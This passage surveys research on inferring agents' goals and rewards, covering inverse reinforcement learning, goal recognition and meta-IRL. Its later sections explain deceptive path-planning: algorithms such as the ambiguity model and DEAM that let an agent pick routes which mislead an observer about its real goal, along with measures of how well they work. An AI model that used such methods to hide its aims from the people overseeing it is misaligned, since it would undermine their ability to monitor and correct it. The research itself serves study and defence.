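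Steinhardt and Evans point out that the error can persist even when the record is complete. An observer who thinks the student enjoys the exercises predicts 99 days out of 100 correctly. An observer who understands the plan could get all 100 right, but a few small mistakes about how the student studies would bring the score below 99. Choosing the model that predicts better would then select the wrong goal. The mistake shows when circumstances change, such as when the student gets a chance to take the exam early and the first observer wrongly expects more exercises.

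More traces don't help if they are all short. Internet companies have brief records of many people, but much less often have a full record of one person over months. If 100 students are at different stages of the same plan, one day's records may show 99 doing exercises and one taking an exam. The observer can't tell whether all 100 have the same plan or one of them simply likes exams. Even long records may have systematic gaps, since a website can log a student's reading but not the exam or the job that follows.

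A longer record can solve this problem in principle. Shah notes in an introduction to Steinhardt and Evans's essay that the worry about short-term data would disappear if the observer had the person's entire policy. The observer would still have to choose between $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$.

### Agents with a known limit on their mistakes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows what an observer can recover without a detailed model of the agents' mistakes. For each agent, the observer needs only an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on how far its total reward falls below the best possible. The observer keeps every reward function under which all the agents stay within their limits. A small enough limit excludes the negated reward $-R$, because an agent that is good at pursuing $R$ is very bad at pursuing $-R$.

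In one experiment, 20 agents had to reach the corner of a 20 × 20 grid that contained 20 portals. Each agent knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. The error measures how much the truly best behaviour loses under the recovered reward. With the bounds, it fell from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method fits the pooled behaviour, in which 19 of the 20 agents ignore any given portal, whereas the bounds also use the behaviour of the one agent that doesn't.

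Another experiment tested the idea with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool correctly. The trained model ranked the right answer above a nearly right one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

However, the guarantees hold only if the limits are true. If $\varepsilon$ is too small for even one agent, the observer may discard the real reward. The paper suggests tuning the limits when they are unknown, which requires some independent way to tell whether the resulting behaviour is good. The limits also can't exclude a constant reward, so the method has to add a preference for rewards that separate the demonstrators from some known bad policy.

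### A goal that is too hard to compute

Even an observer who knows the planner may be unable to infer the reward. *IRL is hard*, an essay on a discussion forum, constructs an environment in which only one bit of the agent's reward is unknown. The agent's moves are messages in a game built on public-key encryption, which it plays as well as any efficient algorithm can. To an observer without the private keys, the messages look random whichever value the bit has. An observer with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and recover the bit. If the encryption is secure, no observer with a realistic amount of computing power can do much better than one who ignores the agent, even after watching a very large number of games.

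One commenter objected that this environment is designed to prevent learning and is a poor guide to ordinary human preferences. The essay's author replied that typical environments probably hide part of the reward in a similar way, but didn't prove it. The author expects the obstacle to disappear if the observer can sometimes take the agent's place without the environment detecting the switch, because the observer could then try both values of the bit and compare the results.

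## When one observation is enough

Despite the discouraging results so far, an observer can sometimes infer a goal from one trace by using prior knowledge. A passer-by who sees someone sprinting after a bus usually knows what the runner wants, mostly because there are few plausible reasons to sprint down that street and the passer-by has seen people run for buses before. Researchers have built both kinds of knowledge into algorithms.

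### Scoring a short list of goals

*Goal recognition* means working out which goal on a given list an agent is pursuing. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed a widely used method in 2009 and 2010. They assume that agents prefer efficient routes, so a goal becomes less probable as the trace departs further from the best route to it. Liu and colleagues describe the observer as comparing the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions with the most efficient alternative. In 2017, Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina applied the idea to path planning.

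Suppose a driver has been on the road for 10 minutes, and the observer knows that the destination is the airport, the station or the stadium. The fastest route from the starting point to the station takes 17 minutes. The station is now another 8 minutes away, so the whole trip would take at least 18. The departure for the station is therefore 17 − 18 = −1.

| Destination | Fastest trip from the start | Time left from here | Departure | Probability |
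|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Station | 17 | 8 | −1 | 0.26 |
| Stadium | 19 | 12 | −3 | 0.04 |

To get the probabilities, the observer takes the exponential of each departure, which gives 1, 0.368 and 0.050, and divides each by their sum, 1.418. The 10 minutes already spent are the same for all three destinations, so they cancel in the division. The observer therefore needs to know only the driver's starting point and current position.

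Liu and colleagues use Q-functions instead of travel times, so that the method also works for goals that aren't places. For each candidate reward $r_i$, they add up how much worse the agent's actions were than the best ones available:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{(s,a)} \Big( Q_i(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') \Big), \qquad P(r_i \mid \text{trace}) = \frac{e^{\Delta_i}\, P(r_i)}{\sum_j e^{\Delta_j}\, P(r_j)}.$$

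Here $P(r_i)$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave $r_i$ before seeing the trace. (Liu and colleagues print the prior outside the sum, so an observer who uses their version has to rescale the results to add up to 1.) If each minute has a reward of $-1$ and there is no discounting, each term in $\Delta_i$ is minus the number of minutes the action wasted, and the totals are the departures in the table. The table assumes equal priors. If the observer had started 80% sure of the station and 10% sure of each of the others, the same trace would leave the station at 74% and the airport at 25%.

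Ziebart and colleagues guess a taxi's destination in almost the same way, except that they sum over all possible routes instead of using only the best one. But they first learned what drivers care about from about 1,850 trips. In goal recognition, the observer already knows how undesirable each route is to the agent, so it doesn't have to learn this from earlier trips.

The observer must also know how strongly the agent dislikes wasting time. Measured in half-minutes, the departures are 0, −2 and −6, and the probabilities become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, although the driver's behaviour is the same. The same problem arises when the observer compares candidates. Lewis and Miller point out that a reward function with large Q-values also produces large Q-differences for suboptimal actions, so a detour counts more heavily against that candidate than against one with small Q-values.

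A longer list of goals makes little difference if the trace separates them. Suppose the trace is optimal for one goal and departs equally far from the best route to each of the others. The observer is 99% sure of the goal once those departures reach about −5.3 with three goals on the list, or −11.5 with a thousand. But the observer can't tell even two goals apart while they share a route. If the stadium were on the road to the airport, the observer couldn't tell which one the driver wanted until the driver stopped at the stadium or went past it.

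People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of an agent moving through a simple maze with several marked goals. Partway along the path, participants rated how likely each goal was. A model that inferred goals by assuming approximately rational planning predicted these ratings closely, and it did best when it allowed the agent to change goals along the way. The calculation for the driver assumes a fixed goal, so a detour in the first minute counts as evidence against a goal for the rest of the trip, even if the driver has since changed plans.

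### A goal that is not on the list

Liu and colleagues define the problem so that the true reward is always among the candidates. If the driver is actually going to a hospital that is not a candidate, the departures might be −20, −21 and −23. The exponentials are tiny, but their ratios are the same as before, so the probabilities are again 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The first of these is for the airport, even though the route would waste 20 minutes if the driver were going there.

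The departures can reveal a problem with the list of goals that the probabilities don't show. Mor Vered and colleagues have proposed dropping a goal when the agent strays too far from the best route to it. An observer who drops every goal knows that something is wrong with the list. Another option is to add "somewhere else" as a fourth candidate with a fixed score of, say, −5. It would get a probability of 0.5% in the original example and be practically certain in the hospital example.

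Neither remedy helps if the true destination is a café next to the station. The trace then fits the station almost perfectly, and the observer becomes confident of the wrong goal. The mistake may not matter until the station closes and the driver still makes the usual trip. An agent that knows how the observer scores possible goals can also choose a route that fits a false one.

### A room with a history

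Sometimes the observer doesn't need to see the agent at all. Imagine that a household robot arrives in a room that people have used for years and finds a vase standing on the shortest path to the door. If the people didn't mind breaking it, somebody would probably have knocked it over by now. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others, turns this argument into an algorithm. The observer sees one state, $s_0$, and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to it:

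$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Each $\tau$ is a possible trace of Alice, the person who was there before, and $\theta$ contains her reward weights. Alice is Boltzmann-rational, so she usually but not always chooses well.

A single state can be strong evidence because it can reflect many actions that the observer never saw. Suppose that people who don't care about the vase break it on half of their walks across the room, and people who do care break it on 5%. An intact vase favours caring by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1, after one walk, and by about 613 to 1 after ten.

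The algorithm searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable:

1. Using the current weights, work out how probable each possible past is, given that it ended in the observed state.
2. For each past, compute how IRL would adjust the weights if the observer had watched it happen.
3. Average these adjustments, giving more weight to the more probable pasts, then update the weights and repeat.

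The observer has to know the dynamics to reconstruct the possible pasts. The researchers also supply the features by hand, such as the number of broken vases, and tell the observer how long Alice has been acting.

They tested the method in small grid worlds. In most of them, the robot has an incomplete instruction, such as one that rewards it for reaching a purple door but includes nothing about vases. The robot adds the reward inferred from the state to the one in the instruction. The table shows where the robot behaved as intended under this method, under the instruction alone, and under each of two general-purpose penalties, one for changing any feature of the environment and one for making states unreachable.

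| Test | Instruction alone | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost states | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pick apples without an instruction | no | no | no | yes |
| Power a train with batteries, as instructed | yes | if small | if small | yes |
| Power the train without an instruction | no | no | no | yes |
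| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

In the apple test, the robot finds two apples in a basket that was empty when Alice started, infers that she wants apples there, and picks more. In the battery test, one of two batteries is missing and the train is running. The robot infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes having batteries, because the two preferences explain the scene almost equally well. It still does the right thing here, but the second inference might lead it to throw batteries away in a house without a train.

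The failure in the last row has the same cause as the trouble with unvisited states in IRL. None of Alice's sensible routes went near that vase, so its survival is no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walks through it. Oddly, the robot avoids this vase if it doesn't know where Alice started, because it then also considers starting points from which the vase would have been in her way, and treats its survival as evidence that she went round it.

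The observer can also be wrong about how long the history is. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. A pristine carpet suggests that people have avoided walking on it and that the robot should too, unless somebody laid it that morning. In the grid worlds, a robot that assumed too short a history was unsure what Alice wanted. A robot that assumed too long a history still inferred correctly what to avoid, but not what to do. For example, if it assumed Alice had taken 100 steps to collect two apples, it would wrongly infer that she didn't care much about apples.

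Some preferences leave no such evidence because people didn't bring about the state that satisfies them. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, for instance, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't infer this preference.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the method to simulated robots, which have too many possible pasts to list. They trained neural networks to run the simulation backwards from the observed state, guessing the previous action and then the previous state. They also replaced the hand-written features with learned ones. A single state isn't enough to learn the features from, because the easiest reward to fit would be 1 for that exact state and 0 for everything else, so they learned the features beforehand from a separate set of recorded movements, mostly random ones.

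By simulating the past from one state of a running two-legged robot called a half-cheetah, the method learned a reward that led to an average score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for a policy trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which just rewards the robot for staying similar to the observed state, scored 6,466, and 12,443 for running backwards. One state can reveal this much because it includes the speed of every joint, which shows which way the robot is running. When the task was to balance a pole, the simple method scored 6 out of 1,000 and simulating the past scored 303, but the recordings used to learn the features for this task included an expert balancing the pole.

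The results also depended on which moment the observer saw. One snapshot of the half-cheetah balancing on its front leg was enough to learn the skill fairly well, since the low speeds showed that it wasn't in the middle of a flip. One snapshot of a jump produced only erratic hopping, and matching the original closely took 50 snapshots.

### Learning which goals are common

An observer can also learn from other agents which goals to expect. In the taxi example, after one bridge crossing, a penalty of $0.5\,\theta^2$ on the bridge weight $\theta$ gave a 60% chance that the driver would take the bridge next time. This penalty pulls the weight towards zero, but the data gave no reason to choose zero as the centre.

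Suppose records of other drivers show that most of them avoid bridges, with weights centred on −2. The penalty becomes $0.5\,(\theta + 2)^2$, and the observer expects a new driver to take the bridge 12% of the time. After one crossing, this estimate rises to only 23%. That is a much better guess than 60% for a typical driver, but a worse one for a driver who loves bridges, who would have to cross four times in a row before the estimate reached 50%.

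*Meta-inverse reinforcement learning* (meta-IRL) learns this kind of prior for much more complicated rewards. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network that computes rewards from images. They looked for initial network parameters $\theta$ that a few demonstrations of a new task could quickly turn into a good reward. For each training task $i$, they split the demonstrations into two groups and solved

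$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\phi_i), \qquad \text{where } \phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The loss $L$ is low when the reward makes the demonstrations probable under the maximum-entropy model. The method uses the first group of demonstrations to adjust the parameters by a step of size $\alpha$, then checks the result on the second group. In a linear model, stopping after a few such steps has much the same effect as applying the penalty from the bridge example, centred at $\theta$. For a neural network, Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation.

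Their first experiment used 1,000 training environments. Each was a map with three objects from a video game, one goal and two obstacles, and the agent preferred dirt to grass. The observer saw demonstrations of a new task on one map, and the researchers tested the inferred reward on another map with the same objects in different places. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the pretrained network lost much less reward than a network trained from scratch. The latter needed 20 or more to catch up.

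The second experiment used simulated houses and 1,004 training tasks, such as fetching a cup and taking it to the bedroom. After five demonstrations of a new task in a familiar house, the pretrained network led to success 77% of the time, compared with 65% for training from scratch. With no demonstrations, the pretrained network's success rate was only 21%. The network had learned from the training tasks what household tasks are like, but it still needed demonstrations to identify the agent's task.

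*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) gives results for a single demonstration. A neural network summarises the demonstrated task in a few numbers, which the reward and the policy both take as input. The training demonstrations come from many tasks and are not labelled by task. The table compares the average true reward earned after one demonstration of a new task with the scores of a random policy and an expert.

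| Task | Random | After one demonstration | Expert | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point to a place in a maze | −51.4 | −7.4 | −5.2 | 95% |
| Walk a four-legged "ant" the right way | −55.7 | 846.2 | 968.8 | 88% |
| Sweep an object to a place | −259.7 | −74.2 | −50.9 | 89% |
| Push a mug to a place | −106.9 | −27.2 | −23.4 | 95% |

The ant can go only forward or backward, so the demonstration has to supply just one bit of information, while in the other tasks it has to supply a position. In effect, the observer has already learned the possible goals from earlier demonstrations and only has to identify which one applies.

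Methods that copied a policy from the demonstration did about as well in most of these tests. They fell behind when the researchers changed the dynamics after the demonstration. When the researchers moved the maze's barrier to the other side, the copied policies scored about −29, while an agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. When they disabled two of the ant's legs, the copied policies scored below zero, while an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 153, compared with the expert's 331.

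Xu and colleagues assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Their network still did better than the alternatives on objects it had never seen, but these objects had the same roles as the old ones, with one goal and two obstacles. An agent that wanted to visit all three objects would have been a harder test. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to very large populations of interacting agents. The method also infers the task from one new trajectory and assumes that the task comes from the training distribution.

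Meta-IRL usually also requires access to the environments of the earlier tasks, so that the algorithm can practise in them. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, drop this requirement, because a robotics lab may have recordings from many homes without being able to rebuild them. They train a network on the recordings to judge whether an action suits the task shown in a demonstration. The agent then practises in the new environment with the reward

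$$d(s_t, a_t) + \lambda\,\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $d$ is the network's judgement and $p$ estimates how many steps the agent is from a state that an expert would visit. Apart from discounting, the second term is potential shaping with $-\lambda p$ as the potential. It helps a lost agent find its way back but doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the information about the goal has to come through $d$. Across navigation, block-stacking and robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded 81% of the time on average, about 25 percentage points more than the best alternative for each task.

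### Learning from agents with known goals

The demonstrators in these experiments were good at their tasks. If the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, demonstrations of other tasks leave the same ambiguity between goals and mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by training a network on examples of behaviour for which the true reward is known. The network infers reward directly from behaviour, without a description of how the agent plans.

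In their main experiments, a simulated robot arm performed 1,280 training tasks. For each task, the network received 100 traces and the true reward in 10,000 randomly chosen states. It could then infer a useful reward from a single trace in which the arm moved at random 87% of the time. In another test, the task was to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the demonstrator only reached towards the destination. An arm trained on the inferred reward brought the object 82% of the way to its goal, compared with 90% for the true reward and no progress for imitation methods.

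The network can even learn from an arm that always reaches for the mirror image of its goal. It can also handle Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that minimises its own reward, if it is trained on similar agents whose rewards are known. But a network trained this way would infer the reverse of an ordinary agent's goal. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover that case, because it requires new traces to come from the same kind of agent as the training traces.

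This method uses a lot of earlier data in place of traces of the new task. For demonstrations that circled around the wrong place, cutting the training set from 1,280 tasks to 80 reduced the arm's progress in the pick-and-place task from 78% to 50%. Also limiting the known rewards to 100 per task reduced it to 2%. When the known rewards missed regions that the arm later explored, the network sometimes predicted rewards there that didn't exist, and the arm learned to collect those instead.

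### Rewards that rarely change

A prior doesn't always reduce the amount of data an observer needs. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank*, study agents whose rewards change over time, like an animal that explores, gets thirsty and later goes home. If the reward can change at every step, far more rewards fit the same behaviour. They therefore prefer the reward with the fewest changes, a *sparsity* prior. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extends each period while one fixed reward can explain the behaviour, and starts a new period when none can. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes.

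They also studied a second prior, under which the reward at every step is a mixture of the same few unknown features. In a 5 × 5 grid, they used it to recover a reward from a known policy, then added barriers to the grid. The recovered reward predicted the agent's new behaviour almost as well as the true reward, and better than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL did.

Both priors are used to choose among rewards that fit a policy, so the observer still has to know the policy. When Shehab and colleagues estimated it from traces of 50 steps each, their algorithm needed 8 million traces to find all five changes in the reward correctly every time. With 200,000 traces, it found only about one change on average. Those 200,000 traces gave about 8,000 visits to each square at each step, enough to estimate the probability of an action to within about 2.5 percentage points at the confidence level they used.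 Within that margin of error, a reward that changes only once can explain the behaviour of an agent whose reward changed five times, and the algorithm picks the simpler reward.

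## A deceptive agent watched once

An agent that knows how an observer scores a short list of goals can work out what the observer will believe after each step, and choose its route accordingly. Most research on this concerns agents that hide a destination. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The observer sees only this journey, so the convoy doesn't have to hide its destination after it arrives.

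### Two measures of deception

The military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley divided deception into *simulation* (showing something false) and *dissimulation* (hiding the truth). Masters and Sardina defined numerical measures of both that depend on the observer's beliefs.

Simulation is the probability of the most likely false goal minus the probability of the real one. The observer in the previous section gave the driver's possible destinations probabilities of 0.71 for the airport, 0.26 for the station and 0.04 for the stadium. If the driver is really going to the station, the simulation score is 0.71 − 0.26 = 0.45. A negative score means the observer's best guess is correct.

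Dissimulation is the entropy of the observer's beliefs,

$$H = -\sum_{g} P(g)\log_2 P(g),$$

which measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when the observer is sure of one goal and highest when all goals look equally likely, which for three goals gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. For the driver, the three terms are about 0.355, 0.505 and 0.170, so the entropy is 1.03 bits.

The entropy of the observer's beliefs doesn't depend on which goal is the real one. It would still be 1.03 bits if the driver were going to the airport, although the observer's best guess would then be right.

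### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. The *last deceptive point* of a route is where the agent takes its last deceptive step. After that, the observer's best guess stays correct until the agent arrives.

An agent can delay this point only so far. Suppose the driver is going to the station, which is 10 minutes from the airport. From the starting point, the fastest trip takes 17 minutes to the station and 15 to the airport. The observer compares the time left to each goal with the fastest trip there from the start. Somewhere on the road between the station and the airport, the two goals are equally probable. If that place is $\beta$ minutes from the station, it is $10 - \beta$ minutes from the airport, so

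$$\beta - 17 = (10 - \beta) - 15, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \beta = 6.$$

Any place less than 6 minutes from the station is more than 4 minutes from the airport, so the observer always considers the station more likely there. However cleverly the driver gets that far, the last six minutes are in plain view. In general,

$$\beta = \frac{c + a - b}{2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shortest distances from the start to the real and the false goal, and $c$ is the distance between the two goals. If there are several false goals, the smallest $\beta$ sets the limit. A false goal right next to the real one can therefore protect an agent almost to the end. If it is 2 minutes away and equally far from the start, the driver is exposed for only the last minute.

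Masters and Sardina compared several kinds of route on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three false goals. Deception becomes impossible within a zone around the real goal, and the table shows how many routes were still deceptive on the way to that zone.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway to the zone | Deceptive just before the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the real goal | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
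| First to a false goal, then to the real one | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Through the place where the two goals tie | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but avoiding truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The last kind of route is only 15% longer than the shortest path, so deception doesn't require long detours. Some honest routes are deceptive too, because the shortest paths to different goals often overlap.

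### Hiding a reward instead of a place

These methods require a map with distances. Liu and colleagues proposed two models that instead use the Q-function scores from the previous section. Both need a Q-function for every candidate reward.

In the *ambiguity model*, the agent goes through the following steps each time it has to act:

1. Drop every action that makes no progress towards the real reward.
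2. For each remaining action, compute what an observer would believe after seeing it.
3. Take the action that leaves the observer's beliefs with the highest entropy.

Suppose the driver is 10 minutes into the trip to the station and can take one of three roads for the next minute. The formula from the previous section gives the observer the following beliefs.

| Next road | Minutes left to airport, station, stadium | Observer's beliefs | Entropy in bits |
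|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 5, 7, 12 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 1.14 |
| Right | 6, 7, 11 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.20 |
| Back | 6, 9, 11 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 1.41 |

Turning back would be the most ambiguous choice, but the first step rules it out because the driver would end up further from the station. Of the other two roads, the right turn has the higher entropy, even though it makes the station the observer's best guess. Going straight on would leave the station tied with the airport in the observer's estimate.

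Liu and colleagues add a rule that prevents this mistake, although they introduced it to stop the agent from zigzagging to keep every goal plausible. When the agent evaluates an action, it ignores any false goal that the action moves away from. The right turn moves away from the airport, so the entropy over the two remaining goals is only 0.53 bits and the driver goes straight on.

In the *irrationality model*, the agent tries to behave in a way that doesn't fit any goal. The irrationality of a trace is 1 minus the largest of the scores $\Delta_i$ from the previous section, which are zero for behaviour that is optimal for goal $i$ and negative otherwise. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

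$$(1-\alpha)\,Q' + \alpha \times \text{irrationality},$$

where $Q'$ is the action's Q-value for the real goal, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example, going straight on has $Q' = 1$ and an irrationality of 2, for a total of $1 + \alpha$. Turning back has $Q' = 0$ and an irrationality of 3, for a total of $3\alpha$. The driver therefore turns back if $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

### How well the two models hide a goal

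Liu and colleagues tested the agents on 40 path-planning problems and ten mazes from the game Pacman. The path-planning maps had 49 × 49 or 100 × 100 squares, with different kinds of obstacles and three or five possible goals. An algorithmic observer estimated the probability of each goal after every tenth of the path.

The average simulation score was −0.24 for an honest agent and −0.16 for the ambiguity model. For the irrationality model, it was −0.13 with $\alpha = 0.3$ and −0.009 with a higher $\alpha$, which the paper gives as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another. All the deceptive agents' scores differed significantly from the honest agent's, although the result for the ambiguity model was close to the usual threshold ($p = 0.04$).

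The scores are still negative, so on average the observer favoured the real goal even when watching the deceptive agents. The ambiguity model gave modest protection, with the real goal ahead of the most likely false one by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for the honest agent. The irrationality model protects the goal better, but at the higher $\alpha$ some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguity model's paths were shorter than those of either irrationality agent.

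The researchers also showed parts of the path-planning routes to 69 people and asked them to estimate the probability of each destination. The participants knew that the agent might be hiding its goal, a possibility the algorithm did not account for. After seeing a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. They were less accurate overall than the algorithm, even when the agent was honest.

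The warning seems to have made participants suspicious even of the honest agent. Early in its routes, they on average considered a false destination more likely than the real one, perhaps because they expected a feint. With three possible goals and three quarters of the path visible, they did slightly better against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent. The difference was less than 3%, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise. Deception worked better with five goals. However, participants had little reason to think hard, since they received \$4 for judging 38 partial routes. They spent about 18 seconds on each.

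### Learning to deceive by trial and error

In the path-planning tests, Liu and colleagues computed accurate Q-functions from the known dynamics. Lewis and Miller found that the ambiguity model works badly if the agent has to learn its Q-functions by trial and error.

The ambiguity model trains an honest subagent for each candidate goal. Each subagent spends most of its training on the direct route to its own goal and learns accurate Q-values there. But an ambiguous route runs between these direct routes, through states that no subagent has explored much. The Q-values there are inaccurate, so the agent can't identify which actions make progress or which are ambiguous, and it sometimes wanders in circles or never reaches its goal.

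Lewis and Miller's remedy, the *deceptive exploration ambiguity model* (DEAM), trains the subagents together on deceptive routes. At each step of training:

1. Every subagent proposes an action.
2. The agent drops proposals that make too little progress towards the real goal.
3. It chooses among the rest, partly at random early in training and increasingly by entropy later on.
4. All the subagents learn from the result, whichever of them proposed the action.

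The early randomness prevents one subagent from taking over. While the Q-values are still inaccurate, the entropy calculation tends to favour the subagent with the largest Q-values. Without this randomness, the agent would keep following that subagent's proposals and collecting its rewards, which would make the problem worse.

The researchers used the same 40 path-planning problems as Liu and colleagues, plus 32 in which the agent could move in any direction. They also ran a pursuit test, in which a "pirate" moving at the agent's speed heads for whichever goal currently looks most likely and tries to catch the agent there. The table gives the averages for the grid maps.

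| Agent | Probability of the real goal | Path cost | Steps after the last deceptive point | Caught by the pirate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.74 | 60.6 | 29.0 | 64.5% |
| Ambiguity model, computed Q-functions | 0.65 | 69.7 | 21.8 | 57.1% |
| Ambiguity model, learned Q-functions | 0.61 | 124 | 80.0 | 79.5% |
| DEAM | 0.62 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 54.0% |

Lewis and Miller report that DEAM's path costs are 1.1 times the optimum, and that those of the ambiguity model with learned Q-functions are 1.6 times the optimum. The average costs in their table imply higher ratios, about 1.3 and 2.0. Either way, training on deceptive routes makes the agent much more efficient.

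The ambiguity model with learned Q-functions has the lowest probability in the table, but the pirate caught this agent most often. The low probability is misleading because an agent that gets lost also hides its destination, so averaging over the path makes getting lost look like success.

DEAM's advantage over honesty is smaller than the probabilities suggest. Its route is about 15 steps longer than the honest one, but the pirate still knows the agent's goal for the last 25 steps, compared with the last 29 on the honest route, and catches the agent more than half the time.

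Lewis and Miller describe two ways in which deception backfired. Sometimes the agent made a detour that lowered the probability of the real goal but left it the pirate's best guess, so the pirate didn't change course and the agent lost time. In other cases the pirate mistook a false goal for the real one, but the false goal was on the pirate's way to the real one. An agent that knew where the pirate was could avoid both mistakes, but neither DEAM nor the ambiguity model uses the pirate's position.

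### An observer with a list but no suspicion

The observer's list in these experiments always contains the real goal and only a few others, which makes the observer's task much easier. However, the algorithmic observer doesn't account for deception. If a convoy drives to a false goal and continues without stopping, a person would immediately rule out that goal. Masters and Sardina's observer uses only the starting point and the current position, so it can keep rating the false goal as most likely until the convoy gets close to the real one. This kind of route's perfect score in their test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would deceive a person.

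This assumption remains common. The planner in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) works for groups of agents, but its adversary is still a passive observer who expects optimal paths. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) replaces the passive observer with one who can interfere with the agent's environment.

In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people videos of agents in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network, and warned them that some of the agents might do harm. The deceptive agents repeatedly went halfway to a dangerous goal and then headed for a random place, as though that were the purpose of the trip. Viewers marked them as suspicious in 88% of trials, almost as often as agents that went straight to a dangerous goal (92%).

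The detours delayed the alarm, which viewers raised after an average of 30 steps for the deceptive agents and 16 for the direct ones. Some of that delay reflects longer routes, but the deceptive agents also got closer to the nearest dangerous goal before viewers raised the alarm, to about 12 steps away instead of 15. Viewers also marked 23% of the harmless agents as suspicious. They only had to decide whether something was wrong, which is easier than naming a destination.

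A deceptive agent is at a disadvantage because it must eventually reach its goal. In path planning, the whole reward is at the destination, so fewer goals remain plausible as the agent approaches it. Liu and colleagues found deception easier in Pacman, and they think this is why. An agent that collects its reward in small amounts along the way may never have to make a final approach that reveals its goal.

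### Observers who see only part of the trace

In all of these experiments, the observer sees every step up to the present, but real observers often miss some. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the normal case and gives the language model that guesses the goal only some of the agent's actions, in the right order.

Missing the end of a trace matters less when the agent is not hiding its goal. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026), a system identified the goals of people doing ordinary activities 67.2% of the time from the first quarter of an episode and 81.4% of the time from the first three quarters. A much simpler method that used only the names of the observed actions did almost as well from the first quarter. People doing everyday tasks evidently choose actions that reveal their goals early, while a deceptive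 agent avoids such actions.

An observer can also learn from not seeing the agent. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be going to the airport or the station, and a camera covers a road taken by 90% of drivers to the airport and 10% of drivers to the station. If the camera hasn't recorded the driver by the time they should have passed, the probability that they are going to the airport falls from 50% to 10%.

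*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes an observer that reasons this way. It moves around a grid, sees at most a 5 × 5 area in front of it, and tracks the probability of every combination of goal and position. There are three possible goals, and the observer succeeds if it gives the real one a probability above 50% by the end.

In large grids where the agent started out of sight, an observer that searched for the agent, followed it and learned only from sightings succeeded 16% of the time. An observer that also treated not seeing the agent as evidence, and always moved towards the agent's most likely position, succeeded 60% of the time. The observers also moved differently, but when Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of inference to identical observations, using the absence of sightings was better in every setting. They assume that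 the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. An agent that did know could stay out of view on purpose, which would make an absence harder to interpret.

In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025), the agent knows what the observer can see and chooses its actions for their effect on her beliefs. It can take a more visible path to make its goal clearer, and an agent hiding its goal could take a less visible one. However, the observer still expects ordinary goal-directed behaviour with some random mistakes, so she is no more alert to deception than the observers in the path-planning experiments.

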